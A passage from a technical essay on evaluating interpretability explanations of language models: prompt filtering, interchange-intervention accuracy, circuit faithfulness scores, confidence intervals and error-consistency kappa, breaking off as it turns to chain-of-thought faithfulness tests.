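The remaining inputs are easier than the original ones, and the difference is larger for weaker networks. For example, suppose half the inputs are easy and half are hard. A strong network gets all the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones right, for an accuracy of 0.9. A weak network gets 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, for an accuracy of 0.4. In both networks, the same explanation succeeds on 95% of pairs in which both inputs are easy and on 75% of all other pairs.

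After filtering, both inputs are easy in 31% of the strong network's pairs and in 77% of the weak network's. The explanation therefore scores 0.81 on the strong network and 0.90 on the weak one, although it is equally good for both. A researcher who knows what makes an input hard could reveal this by reporting easy and hard pairs separately.

MIB's results may have this kind of bias. On the science questions, the best alignment for the position of the correct option scores 88% in Gemma and 84% in Llama. Gemma answers fewer of these questions correctly, especially after the letters change, so its score covers a smaller and probably easier share of the pairs. The published numbers don't show whether this explains the difference.

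Filtering also selects lucky answers when the recorded behaviour is noisy. Suppose a researcher draws one answer per prompt from the network's output probabilities, and the chance of a correct answer is 90% on half of the prompts and 50% on the others. The researcher keeps the 70% of prompts that the network answered correctly. Accuracy on these prompts is 100% on the first draw but would be only 76% on a second. A researcher who uses the first draw both to select prompts and to measure performance therefore overestimates the full model's accuracy. A circuit that behaves exactly like the model would then score 0.76 on new draws, and the shortfall would look like a flaw in the circuit.

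The remedy is to select prompts using one run and measure the model's performance on another. This requires an extra run, which shows that some mistakes remain after filtering. A stricter filter removes more of them but skews the sample further toward easier prompts. If the researcher keeps only prompts with five correct answers out of five, accuracy on a new draw rises to 88%, but only 31% of the prompts remain, and 95% of those come from the easier half.

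A model can be right by luck even if the researcher always records its top answer, which normally stays the same when the run is repeated. GPT-2 Small picks the right option on 23% of MIB's easier science questions, and random guessing would achieve 25%. If we kept only the questions it got right, most would be lucky guesses. Reordering the options and asking again removes many of these, because a random guesser has a one in four chance of passing one check but only a one in sixteen chance of passing two. MIB's rule that the model must also answer the altered questions correctly helps in the same way.

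To compare several networks on the same inputs, researchers can keep only the inputs that all of them answer correctly. The weakest network limits the size of this set. If two networks have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.4, at most 40% of inputs and 16% of independently drawn input pairs remain. If adding another network shrinks the set, researchers have to recalculate the earlier scores.

The common set can also exclude the most interesting behaviour. Rai and colleagues studied seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. All seven were at least 99% accurate when the code needed one or two closing parentheses. But GPT-2 XL always failed when the code needed three, and all four GPT-2 models always failed when the code needed four, so the common set would contain none of these harder prompts.

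### Mistakes with a mechanism of their own

A typical prompt in that study ends with `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. The models have a single token, the unit of text they read and write, for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so they can complete the code in one step. Rai and colleagues measured how much individual components raise or lower the output score of each of these tokens. The components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and neurons in the feed-forward layers.

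Most components were reliable for only one number of parentheses, if any. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 attention heads were at least 70% accurate on exactly one of the four prompt types, and six reached that accuracy on exactly two. One head was nearly always right on all four, while the whole model averaged 96%. Many components raised the scores of correct and incorrect tokens together. The model's answer depends on the sum of these contributions, so it can be wrong even when some components raise the correct token's score the most. Rai and colleagues conclude that the mistakes occur when faulty components outweigh sound ones.

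They tested this by multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy from 0% to about 100% on new prompts that needed three or four closing parentheses. The model already had components that could produce the right answer, but they had too little influence.

These mistakes recur on every prompt of the same type and have an identifiable cause, so they are not measurement noise. Discarding them removes the evidence for how the components compete. Rai and colleagues ran into this problem with the circuit search they used as a comparison method, which needed correctly answered prompts. For prompts with four closing parentheses, they found no circuit in the five of seven models that had an accuracy of 0% or 1%. An explanation that adds up sound and faulty contributions could account for both right and wrong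 answers with one mechanism.

The experiment shows that strengthening the sound heads can correct the mistakes, but it doesn't establish that the faulty components cause them. Weakening those components would test that more directly. The successful set of heads also isn't unique, since strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads in Pythia-6.9b raised accuracy on prompts with four closing parentheses to about 100%. In GPT-2 Small, strengthening heads did not solve these prompts.

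### The network's own answers as the target

Researchers can keep the mistakes without fully explaining them by using the network's own answers as the target. Muratore and Mathis (2026) do this for multiple-choice questions in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. Suppose the network chooses the fourth option on the source question. If a set of directions carries the position of the chosen option, swapping the source's values along those directions into the base should make the network choose the fourth option there too, whether or not that option was correct on the source question.

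They trained several sets of directions at the same place in Gemma-2 2B, using 2,241 school science questions. The model answered 79.7% of these correctly, and no question was excluded. The sets differed only in the target for each training swap. Muratore and Mathis then tested them on 589 pairs of new questions, including 111 pairs in which the model answered the source question wrongly. The swap transferred the model's wrong answer in the following share of those 111 pairs:

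- 85.9% when the training target was the model's probabilities for all four options;
- 79.3% when the target was only the model's top option;
- 72.1% when the target was the correct option.

About half of the improvement over training on correct answers comes from using the model's own choice, and the rest from also using its probabilities. A version that kept only the top option and its probability reached 84.7%, so most of the gain from probabilities comes from the model's confidence in its choice.

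A perfect transfer of the model's choices would score 100% if the target were the model's choice, but 81% if the target were the correct answer, because it would fail on all 111 pairs with a wrong source answer. The best directions transferred the model's choice in 94.8% of all pairs and 86% of those with a wrong source answer, which implies about 97% of those with a correct one. Leaving out the model's mistakes would therefore have excluded the pairs on which the explanation works less well.

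The choice of target also affects which directions score best. On MIB's own score, which uses correct answers and filtered pairs, the directions trained on correct answers did slightly better, at 71.45% compared with 70.03%. Filtering the training data mattered less. On the colour questions, Muratore and Mathis found that including wrongly answered questions in training lowered the score by only 0.9 points, from 90.24% to 89.34%.

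This method removes model error from the target, but passing the test reveals little about how the network makes its choice, because a location that only stores the final choice would also pass. The network's answers are also not enough to test every intermediate variable. In the price task, "Yes" implies that both boundary variables are true, but "No" doesn't show which one is false. Predicting the effect of swapping the upper-bound variable therefore requires a causal model of how the network makes its mistakes.

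### Different mechanisms for different inputs

A combined causal model is one way to make an explanation richer. Pîslar and colleagues build it from several causal models that share input and output variables but have different intermediate ones. They divide the inputs into groups and assign one model to each group. For each input, only the assigned model's variables are active.

In one of their illustrations, the task is to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. If X is at most 3, the combined model first calculates X + Y and then adds Z. If X is between 4 and 6, it starts with Y + Z. If X is larger, it adds all three numbers at once.

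They applied the idea to layer 7 of their GPT-2 adding network. With numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs, which they divided as follows:

1. For each candidate causal model, they learned which directions in the network best match its intermediate variable.
2. For each pair of inputs, they swapped these directions both ways and recorded a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the share of the two swaps that gave the predicted sum.
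3. For each candidate, they ranked the inputs by how well their swaps worked and added them to a group one at a time, as long as the group's IIA stayed above a chosen threshold.
4. They assigned the largest group to its candidate, removed those inputs and repeated the process with the rest.
5. They assigned any leftover inputs to the trivial model, which holds only the final total and makes no claim about the steps before it.

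The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned a non-trivial model. Increasing strength usually reduces faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives a perfect IIA but a strength of zero, while assigning every input to one informative model gives full strength but usually a lower IIA. In the arithmetic experiment, combinations of models covered more inputs than single models when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1. At 0.8, this advantage disappeared because single models covered as many inputs.

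A second experiment used logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. With a required IIA of 1, no single model in the comparisons covered more than about half the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another covered 88%.

Filtering has a similar trade-off, because it raises the score by leaving some inputs out of the claim. An IIA of 0.90 on 16% of pairs is a weaker result than the same IIA on 81% of pairs. Reports of a filtered score should therefore always include the share of pairs that remained.

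These two networks made no task errors, so the experiments show only that combined models can describe different ways of reaching correct answers. But the definition also allows component models that give wrong answers. For the network with the slack comparison, a researcher could use a model with the 50-cent tolerance for amounts near the upper bound and the ordinary model elsewhere. It is still unknown whether this works for a real language model's mistakes.

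### Fitting the errors or predicting them

An explanation with enough special cases can fit any network, including all its mistakes. In the extreme case, a table that lists the network's output for every tested swap has an IIA of 1 but explains nothing. Combined causal models are vulnerable to a milder form of this problem, because Pîslar and colleagues chose the groups using the same swaps they used to score them.

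The comparison with single models also favours the combinations by design, because the procedure starts with the largest group that any single candidate can cover and later steps can only add inputs. If each swap between the 64 logical expressions succeeded independently with a probability of 0.8, an exhaustive search would still typically find, by chance, a group of about 11 inputs in which every swap works. The reported coverage of 75% and 88% is far higher, but selection could still explain part of the gain from combining models.

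The score also leaves out swaps between inputs in different groups. With two equal groups, it omits about half of all pairs, and with ten equal groups, about nine tenths. If every input had its own group, there would be no pairs left to test.

The best reply to the objection is to test the explanation on new inputs. Suppose the network with the slack comparison answers 85% of prompts correctly. A list of its known mistakes, with correct answers for all other prompts, would match the network perfectly on the old prompts but on only about 85% of new ones. The 50-cent rule would match it on both, so the rule captures a pattern in the mistakes. The test by Muratore and Mathis gives some evidence of this kind because their directions transferred wrong answers on questions that they had not used in training. But it doesn't show that anyone could predict those wrong answers from the questions.

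Li and colleagues test whether the grouping generalizes by training a classifier to predict which group each new input belongs to. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about them. The explanation was that the model finds the relevant statement by its position. Only 24% of input pairs gave the predicted answers when swapped both ways, but the explanation worked well for the first three statements and the last one. The IIA was 90% among new inputs that a classifier selected using this rule, and 98% among those selected by a classifier that used features of the model's internal activations.

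However, a grouping can generalize even when the explanation is poor. Li and colleagues also tested directions that were supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA on new inputs was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A classifier reproduced these groups with 90% accuracy. Swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should not change any answer, so a swap that does nothing would also pass. A test on new inputs therefore has to include swaps that should change the answer, and swaps between groups.

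## Circuit scores as a fraction of the full model's performance

Circuit researchers rarely divide by task accuracy, because their usual score already contains a correction for how well the model does the task. The standard formula, which MIB uses for its circuit track, is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here m measures performance, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it replaced, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its replacement value. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes m as a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the altered prompt. The denominator is the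 gap in m between the empty circuit and the full model, and f is the share of that gap that the circuit recovers.

Suppose a model favours "are" by 2.5 logits after "The keys on the cabinet" and favours "is" by 1.5 logits after "The key on the cabinet". Under resampling, the empty circuit behaves like the model on the altered prompt, so m(∅) is −1.5 and the range is 4.0. A circuit that favours "are" by 1.7 logits scores (1.7 + 1.5) / 4.0 = 0.80. A circuit that favours "is" by 0.5 logits scores 0.25, even though it gives the wrong answer. The formula therefore corrects for the strength of the model's preference, not for how often the model is right. Dividing f by task accuracy as well would correct for performance twice.

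### One curve, two summaries

Most methods rank the network's connections by importance, and a cut-off turns the ranking into a circuit. MIB's circuit track uses nine cut-offs, from 0.1% to 50% of the connections, and summarizes the resulting curve in two numbers, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

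k is the proportion of connections in the circuit, and a sum over the tested sizes approximates each integral. A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. MIB uses CPR to measure how well a method finds the parts that help performance, and CMD to measure how well it finds all the parts that affect behaviour. Suppose a method's circuits score 2 over half of the sizes and 0 over the other half. The method's CPR is 1, the same as if its circuits matched the model at every size, but its CMD is 1, which is very poor.

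A useless ranking can still have a CPR above 0 and a CMD below 1. For example, if its circuits recover none of the model's performance until they include 50% of the connections, and f then rises in a straight line to 1 for the full model, the CPR is 0.25 and the CMD is 0.75. Random rankings in the shared task had CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75 on the language models.

Both integrals give equal weight to equal steps in size, so circuits with up to 2% of the connections get 2% of the weight, and those with more than 50% get half. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object to this weighting because nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour by the time a circuit contains half of the components. They compared two curves for grammatical agreement in the model Qwen3-1.7B. One rose early, with small circuits, and the other rose late and then went above 1. CPR and CMD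 both scored the late curve better. The paper's own summary score, which gives small circuits more weight by using a logarithmic scale of size, scored the early one better.

### Results of the 2025 shared task

In MIB's original comparison, the best methods either estimated each connection's effect or learned which connections to keep. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task then invited other researchers to improve on these results, and three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The table compares one of MIB's gradient-based methods with two of the entries. The "hybrid ensemble" averages the scores of four methods. "Stable edge selection" discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign when the training data change, and adjusts the mix of helpful and harmful connections. "Recipient" is the task about who received the apple, and "colours" is the multiple-choice task about the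 colours of objects.

| Method | GPT-2, recipient: CMD | CPR | Qwen-2.5, recipient: CMD | CPR | Qwen-2.5, colours: CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.04 | 1.19 |
| Stable edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 | 0.08 | 1.04 |

On the recipient task, the ensemble has the highest CPR of the three and stable edge selection has the lowest CMD. The disagreement between the two metrics is larger on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 8B, where stable edge selection has a much worse CMD than the gradient-based method (0.45 compared with 0.14) but a better CPR (1.22 compared with 1.05). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

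The CPR and CMD scores in a given table row can't describe the same circuits. For any single curve, CMD is at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 1.85 implies a CMD of at least 0.85, but the table lists 0.03. A likely reason is that the same importance scores can be ranked by signed effect, which selects the connections that help, or by absolute effect, which also includes those that hurt. A method can therefore do well on both metrics without finding one set of circuits that does well on both.

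Some of the differences may also be noise. The private test set has 1,000 prompts for the recipient task but only 50 for the colour questions. If a circuit's logit difference varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 logits, the standard error of its average is 0.06 logits with 1,000 prompts and 0.28 with 50. With a range of 4.0, these become standard errors of 0.016 and 0.07 in f. Comparing methods on the same prompts cancels some of this noise, but with only 50 prompts, a CMD of 0.04 is not clearly better than one of 0.08.

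The organizers kept the leaderboard open after the shared task, but researchers have also published MIB scores in their own papers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD and takes the results of competing methods from the original benchmark. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports both metrics. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the public test prompts, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

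### Small denominators

The formula divides by the range, so a small range magnifies every error in the numerator. The table shows how an error of 0.1 in a circuit's logit difference affects its score, and what score a circuit gets if its logit difference is 0.5 above the empty circuit's.

| Range in logits | Change in f from an error of 0.1 | f of a circuit at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
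| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Errors in m(N) and m(∅) also affect f. An error in m(N) changes f by about f times as much as an error of the same size in m(C), and an error in m(∅) changes it by about 1 − f times as much. For a circuit with a score near 1, it is therefore as important to measure the full model's logit difference precisely as the circuit's, while errors in the empty circuit's logit difference have little effect.

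Low accuracy is a warning sign of a small range, but an imperfect one. Consider two hypothetical models on the grammatical task:

- One favours "are" by 0.15 logits after the plural prompt and "is" by 0.15 after the singular one. It is always right, but its range is only 0.3.
- The other favours "is" by 0.5 logits after the plural prompt and by 4.5 after the singular one. It is always wrong on the plural prompt, but its range is 4.0.

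In MIB's accuracy table, GPT-2 Small scores 0.00 on addition and Llama-3.1 8B scores 0.96. This is a good reason to study addition in Llama first, but we can't infer GPT-2's range from its accuracy, because the model might never rank the correct sum first and still raise that sum's logit when the question changes.

MIB and the shared task focus on pairs of models and tasks with an accuracy of at least 75%. The shared task's results cover 12 of the 24 possible pairs of four models and six tasks. They include Llama on all six tasks but GPT-2 only on the recipient task. They leave out Qwen on arithmetic and science questions, and Gemma on arithmetic and the harder science questions. Gemma's error rate explains its omission from the harder science questions, since Zhang and colleagues found that it got 38.4% of the training questions wrong. Its omission from arithmetic is less clear, because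 MIB's other track does test Gemma on addition. One possible reason is that Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits, which is why Zhang and colleagues left them out of their subtraction test.

*Circuit Fingerprints* also omits GPT-2 from the colour questions because it concludes that the model has no circuit for them. Low accuracy is not enough to support that conclusion, since a model can fail a task even though it contains components that favour the right answer, as the experiments on closing parentheses showed.

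### Scores above 1

A circuit can outperform the full model if some of the replaced parts hurt performance. Suppose the helpful parts of a model add 5 logits to the correct answer and the harmful parts subtract 1, with the empty circuit at 0. The range from the empty circuit to the full model is 4 logits, so a circuit with only the helpful parts scores 5/4 = 1.25. If the harmful parts subtract 4.7 instead, the range shrinks to 0.3 and the same circuit scores 16.7. A small range can therefore come from two strong mechanisms that nearly cancel, in which case the model that makes more mistakes gets the higher circuit score.

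Adding part of the model to a circuit can also lower the circuit's score. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which one node does the task alone and two others always add +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit containing only the first node and the +1 node fails completely. Removing the +1 node or adding the −1 node restores full performance, so the low score alone doesn't show whether the circuit has too many parts or too few.

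The circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested on the recipient task scored near or above 1 but did not reproduce most of GPT-2's mistakes. Under mean replacement, one automated method's circuits had an average f of 1.486 and reproduced 11.4% of the mistakes. The hand-made circuit scored 0.956 and reproduced 15.2%. Another automated circuit had nearly the same score, 0.987, but reproduced 41.7%.

GPT-2 has attention heads that lower the logits of names in the prompt, as well as heads that raise them. When Zhang and colleagues added attention heads at 63 positions to the hand-made circuit, the share of the model's mistakes it reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Its agreement on correctly answered prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The added heads contribute to the model's behaviour even though the circuit does the task well without them, so an explanation of that behaviour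 should include them.

Overshooting raises CPR, whereas CMD counts it as an error. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large overshoot on the recipient task for Matryoshka Attribution, a competing method. On MIB's public test prompts, their own method achieved a better CMD than the circuits released with Matryoshka Attribution. Capping f at 1 makes a circuit at 1.67 look the same as one that matches the model, and reporting the uncapped score avoids this.

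### Averages and their uncertainty

A researcher can calculate f for each prompt and average the results, or average the logit differences first and then divide. The two procedures can give very different answers. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The per-prompt scores are 0.90 and 2.50, which average 1.70. Dividing the average logit differences gives 2.05 / 2.10 = 0.98.

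The second procedure is equivalent to a weighted average of the separate scores, in which each prompt's weight is its share of the total range:

$$f = \sum_i w_i f_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad w_i = \frac{m_i(N) - m_i(\emptyset)}{\sum_j \left[m_j(N) - m_j(\emptyset)\right]}$$

Dividing averages is more stable because prompts with a tiny range have little weight. Vaidyanathan et al. and Zhang et al. both do this. But an overshoot on one prompt can cancel a shortfall on another, and prompts where the model's decision is close hardly affect the score.

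Circuits also often fail on close decisions. Zhang and colleagues tested a circuit with 2% of Llama's connections on the harder science questions. It agreed with the model on 80.0% of the questions the model got right and 54.9% of those it got wrong. But among correct answers with margins as narrow as those of the mistakes, it agreed on only 46.7%. This circuit seems to have trouble with close decisions whether or not the model is right. On the recipient task, however, circuits still reproduced mistakes less often than correct answers after the same matching, so narrow margins don't fully explain the gap there.

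The uncertainty of f should include the uncertainty of the range. A common shortcut treats the denominator as a known constant, which makes the interval too narrow or too wide, depending on how the two measurements vary together. Fieller's method avoids this. For each prompt, let a be the part of the range that the circuit recovers and b the full range. If the true score is φ, then a − φb averages zero over all possible prompts. The 95% interval contains every φ for which the sample average of a − φb is statistically compatible with zero:

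$$(\bar a - \varphi \bar b)^2 \le 1.96^2\left(s_a^2 - 2\varphi s_{ab} + \varphi^2 s_b^2\right)$$

Bars mark sample averages, s² is the squared standard error of an average, and s with two subscripts is the covariance of the two averages. The next table applies the formula to three invented models. In each, the circuit scores 0.80, both averages have a standard error of 0.1 logits, and their correlation is 0.5.

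| Average range in logits | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.20 to 1.85 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | no limits |

In the last row, the range is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the data do not exclude any value of f. The middle row is almost as uninformative, even though its range is clearly different from zero. In this example, the range must be about 18 standard errors from zero to estimate f within ±0.1.

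A bootstrap is easier to apply and doesn't assume that the averages follow a normal distribution. The researcher draws a new sample of prompts from the original one with replacement, recalculates both averages on that sample, takes their ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Each draw has to use the same prompts in the numerator and denominator, or the interval won't account for the correlation between the two averages.

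The bootstrap can mislead when the range is close to zero. In the last row of the table, the range would be negative in about 7% of the draws, so f would jump between large positive and large negative values. The software would still print two finite limits, which would not show that the data are compatible with any score. Researchers should therefore report the range and its standard error next to f.

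### Distances, reference interventions and refusing to divide

One alternative is to leave out the denominator. In the original study of the recipient task, as Niels and Iván describe it, a circuit is faithful if the absolute difference between its performance and the full model's is small. This avoids dividing by a small number and counts overshooting as an error, but it makes weak models look easy to explain. If the range is 0.3 logits, the empty circuit is only 0.3 away from the full model. A circuit that recovers 90% of a 4.0-logit range is 0.4 away, so it scores worse than that empty circuit.

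Another unscaled measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the circuit gives every possible answer the same probability as the model does. It reflects the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. The three automated methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on the recipient task all used KL divergence to find their circuits, but those circuits still matched the model's mistakes poorly. In a follow-up with one of these methods, giving mistakes half the weight during the search raised the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. As with logit differences, also reporting the empty circuit's divergence would show how much there was to recover.

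A researcher can also divide by the effect of a reference intervention. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) did this for activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state to change its answers. They started from prompts with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. For the reference, they replaced the final token's internal state with the one from the correct prompt, at a chosen layer and every later layer. They divided each intervention's average gain by the reference's and calculated intervals with a paired bootstrap.

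| Intervention | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the state at all remaining layers | 1 (4.41 logits) | 1 (2.64 logits) |
| Replacing the state at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Adding the steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The reference has a large effect in both models, so small denominators aren't a problem for these ratios. Even with only 64 prompts per model, the 95% interval for replacing the state at one layer in Qwen was only 0.005 to 0.023. But the scores depend on the size of the reference's effect. Steering moved the answer by about 2.4 logits in Qwen and 2.2 in Llama, calculated by multiplying the fractions by the reference gains, yet the score is much higher in Llama. Shih and colleagues also note that an intervention can score above 1 because the reference is not an upper limit.

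The software library CircuitKIT, described in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), instead marks f as invalid and reports no number if the range in the denominator is smaller than a set threshold or has the wrong sign. For datasets it imports automatically, the library also checks whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether the logit difference is large enough before it searches for a circuit. Checking both is sensible because, as the two hypothetical models showed, either accuracy or the logit difference can be acceptable when the other isn't.

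A fixed threshold in logits doesn't account for noise, though. A range of 0.3 is adequate if its standard error is 0.01 but nearly useless if the standard error is 0.2. It would be better to set the threshold at two standard errors or more, because Fieller's interval is unbounded when the range is less than about two standard errors.

Leaving some ratios undefined can also exclude informative cases. CircuitKIT has a separate score that divides a circuit's performance by that of a random circuit of the same size, and it shows a symbol instead of a number if the random circuit's performance is zero or negative. This happened in seven of the twelve model-task pairs that Seth and colleagues tested. In these pairs the discovered circuit did well while the random one failed completely, so averaging the remaining ratios would leave out the clearest successes.

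## Adjusting for chance agreement

Researchers can measure how much of a circuit's success could be luck by comparing it with a random circuit. If the score counts matching answers, they can calculate this amount instead, as social scientists do when comparing human raters and vision researchers do when comparing people with neural networks.

### How much agreement to expect

Suppose a circuit and the full model are each right on 90% of prompts, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of prompts and both are wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%, even though the circuit gives no information about where the model fails. If each were right on half the prompts, they would match on 50%.

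Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a score called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

The observed agreement is the share of items on which both sources are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is the share that two independent sources with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would reach. The score is 1 if the two sources fail on exactly the same items, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, applied to right and wrong answers. Like the random-rotation baselines for IIA, expected agreement is a lower bound, but it comes from a formula instead of an experiment.

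The same observed agreement of 0.93 can give very different scores. The margins in the table come from the usual large-sample formula for kappa.

| Accuracy of both sources | Expected agreement | Kappa | 95% margin with 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.26 | ±0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.78 | ±0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.85 | ±0.05 |

In each row, the sources disagree on 7% of items. At an accuracy of 0.95, each source is wrong on 5% of items and both are wrong on the same 1.5%, so the second source shares 30% of the first one's mistakes. At an accuracy of 0.60, it shares 91% of them. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation of kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two sources are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers the second would have to copy from the first, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement.

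Correcting for chance agreement can reveal mismatches between a circuit and its model that are hard to see in the raw average. For example, the hand-made circuit failed to reproduce 86% of the 225 mistakes GPT-2 made on 26,000 prompts. If that circuit matched the model on 99% of the other prompts, its total agreement would be 98.3%, but its kappa would be only 0.11.

### High accuracy and unequal accuracy

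The denominator of kappa shrinks as accuracy rises, so highly accurate models have the noisiest scores. If both sources are perfect, kappa is undefined, because there are no mistakes to compare. If exactly one is perfect, expected and observed agreement both equal the other source's accuracy, so kappa is zero. Klein and colleagues found that small samples bias kappa downwards when accuracy is nearly perfect, because some resampled test sets contain no mistakes by one of the sources. When they added confidence intervals to published comparisons of vision models, many differences between models were not statistically significant.

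Error consistency is therefore useless for explanations that always predict the correct answer, such as the four causal models for the price task. Each would have a kappa of zero with Alpaca, however well the swaps worked. Researchers can avoid this by applying Cohen's kappa to the "Yes" and "No" answers themselves. If the causal model predicts both answers equally often, the expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 2 × IIA − 1, so an IIA of 0.86 becomes 0.72. This changes the scale but not the ranking, and it doesn't correct for Alpaca's mistakes.

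Unequal accuracies also limit the score. If two sources' accuracies differ by d, they must disagree on at least a share d of the items. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) show in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that kappa then can't exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

This affects one of the best-known results in the field. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The average kappa was 0.068 between the vision network ResNet-50 and people, and 0.331 between people. People named the shape correctly on about 78% of the images and ResNet-50 on 18%. With those accuracies, the highest possible kappa is about 0.12, and ResNet-50's kappa was more than half of that. The gap in accuracy is itself a difference in behaviour, but the low kappa adds less evidence of a difference than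 the comparison with 0.331 suggests.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items so that the reference source is right on exactly half of them. Expected agreement is then 0.5, whatever the other source's accuracy. For a circuit, the reference is the full model, and kappa becomes

$$\kappa = r + w - 1$$

where r is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit matches and w is the share of its mistakes. With r = 0.99 and w = 0.14, kappa is 0.13. This gives mistakes the same weight as correct answers, which makes sense if the explanation should cover both. But it also shrinks the test set, since a model with 225 mistakes allows only 450 prompts.

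### Shared habits and different mistakes

Two sources can also agree because they both favor the same answer. Suppose two networks each answer "Yes" at random 80% of the time, regardless of the question, while the correct answer is "Yes" in half of the cases. Each is right 50% of the time, so the agreement expected from their accuracy is 0.50. But both tend to be right when the answer is "Yes" and wrong when it is "No", so they agree on 68% of questions and their error consistency is 0.36. Cohen's kappa applied to the answers is 0, because it accounts for how often each network answers "Yes".

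Qian and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. They also traced much of the high error consistency between vision networks to a shared bias from the way earlier researchers had converted the networks' outputs into broad categories. Their alternative, decision variable correlation, measures how closely two sources' underlying preferences vary together from item to item, and a constant preference for one answer doesn't affect it. Circuit researchers could correlate the logit differences of the circuit and the full model in the same way, but a circuit with half the model's logit difference on every prompt would still score 1.

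With more than two possible answers, two sources can be wrong in different ways, which error consistency counts as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fix this for multiple-choice questions. Their observed agreement is the probability that two language models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its output probabilities. For questions with n options, their expected agreement is

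$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

where each p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. The division by n − 1 reflects that two models that are both wrong may choose different wrong options. With four options and averages of 0.60, the expected agreement is 0.41 instead of 0.52.

Using probabilities makes the score more sensitive, but a circuit can then score 0 even if it reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. For example, suppose the model and the circuit both give 60% to the correct answer on every yes/no question. Observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so the circuit scores 0. Goel and colleagues also allow a version that gives the top answer a probability of 1, which is better for circuits if the goal is to match the model's answers.

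### A correction that made a score follow accuracy

Kappa at least has a known relationship with accuracy. Research on chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, provides the clearest example of an unexpected relationship. The interventions in this research are on text instead of a network's internals, but the corrections have the same form as those for IIA and circuits.

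Lanham and colleagues (2023) proposed a test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. The model answers each question once with written reasoning and once without it. If the answer stays the same, the model apparently didn't need the reasoning, so the share of unchanged answers is used to measure unfaithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) applied this test to 15 models from three families on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

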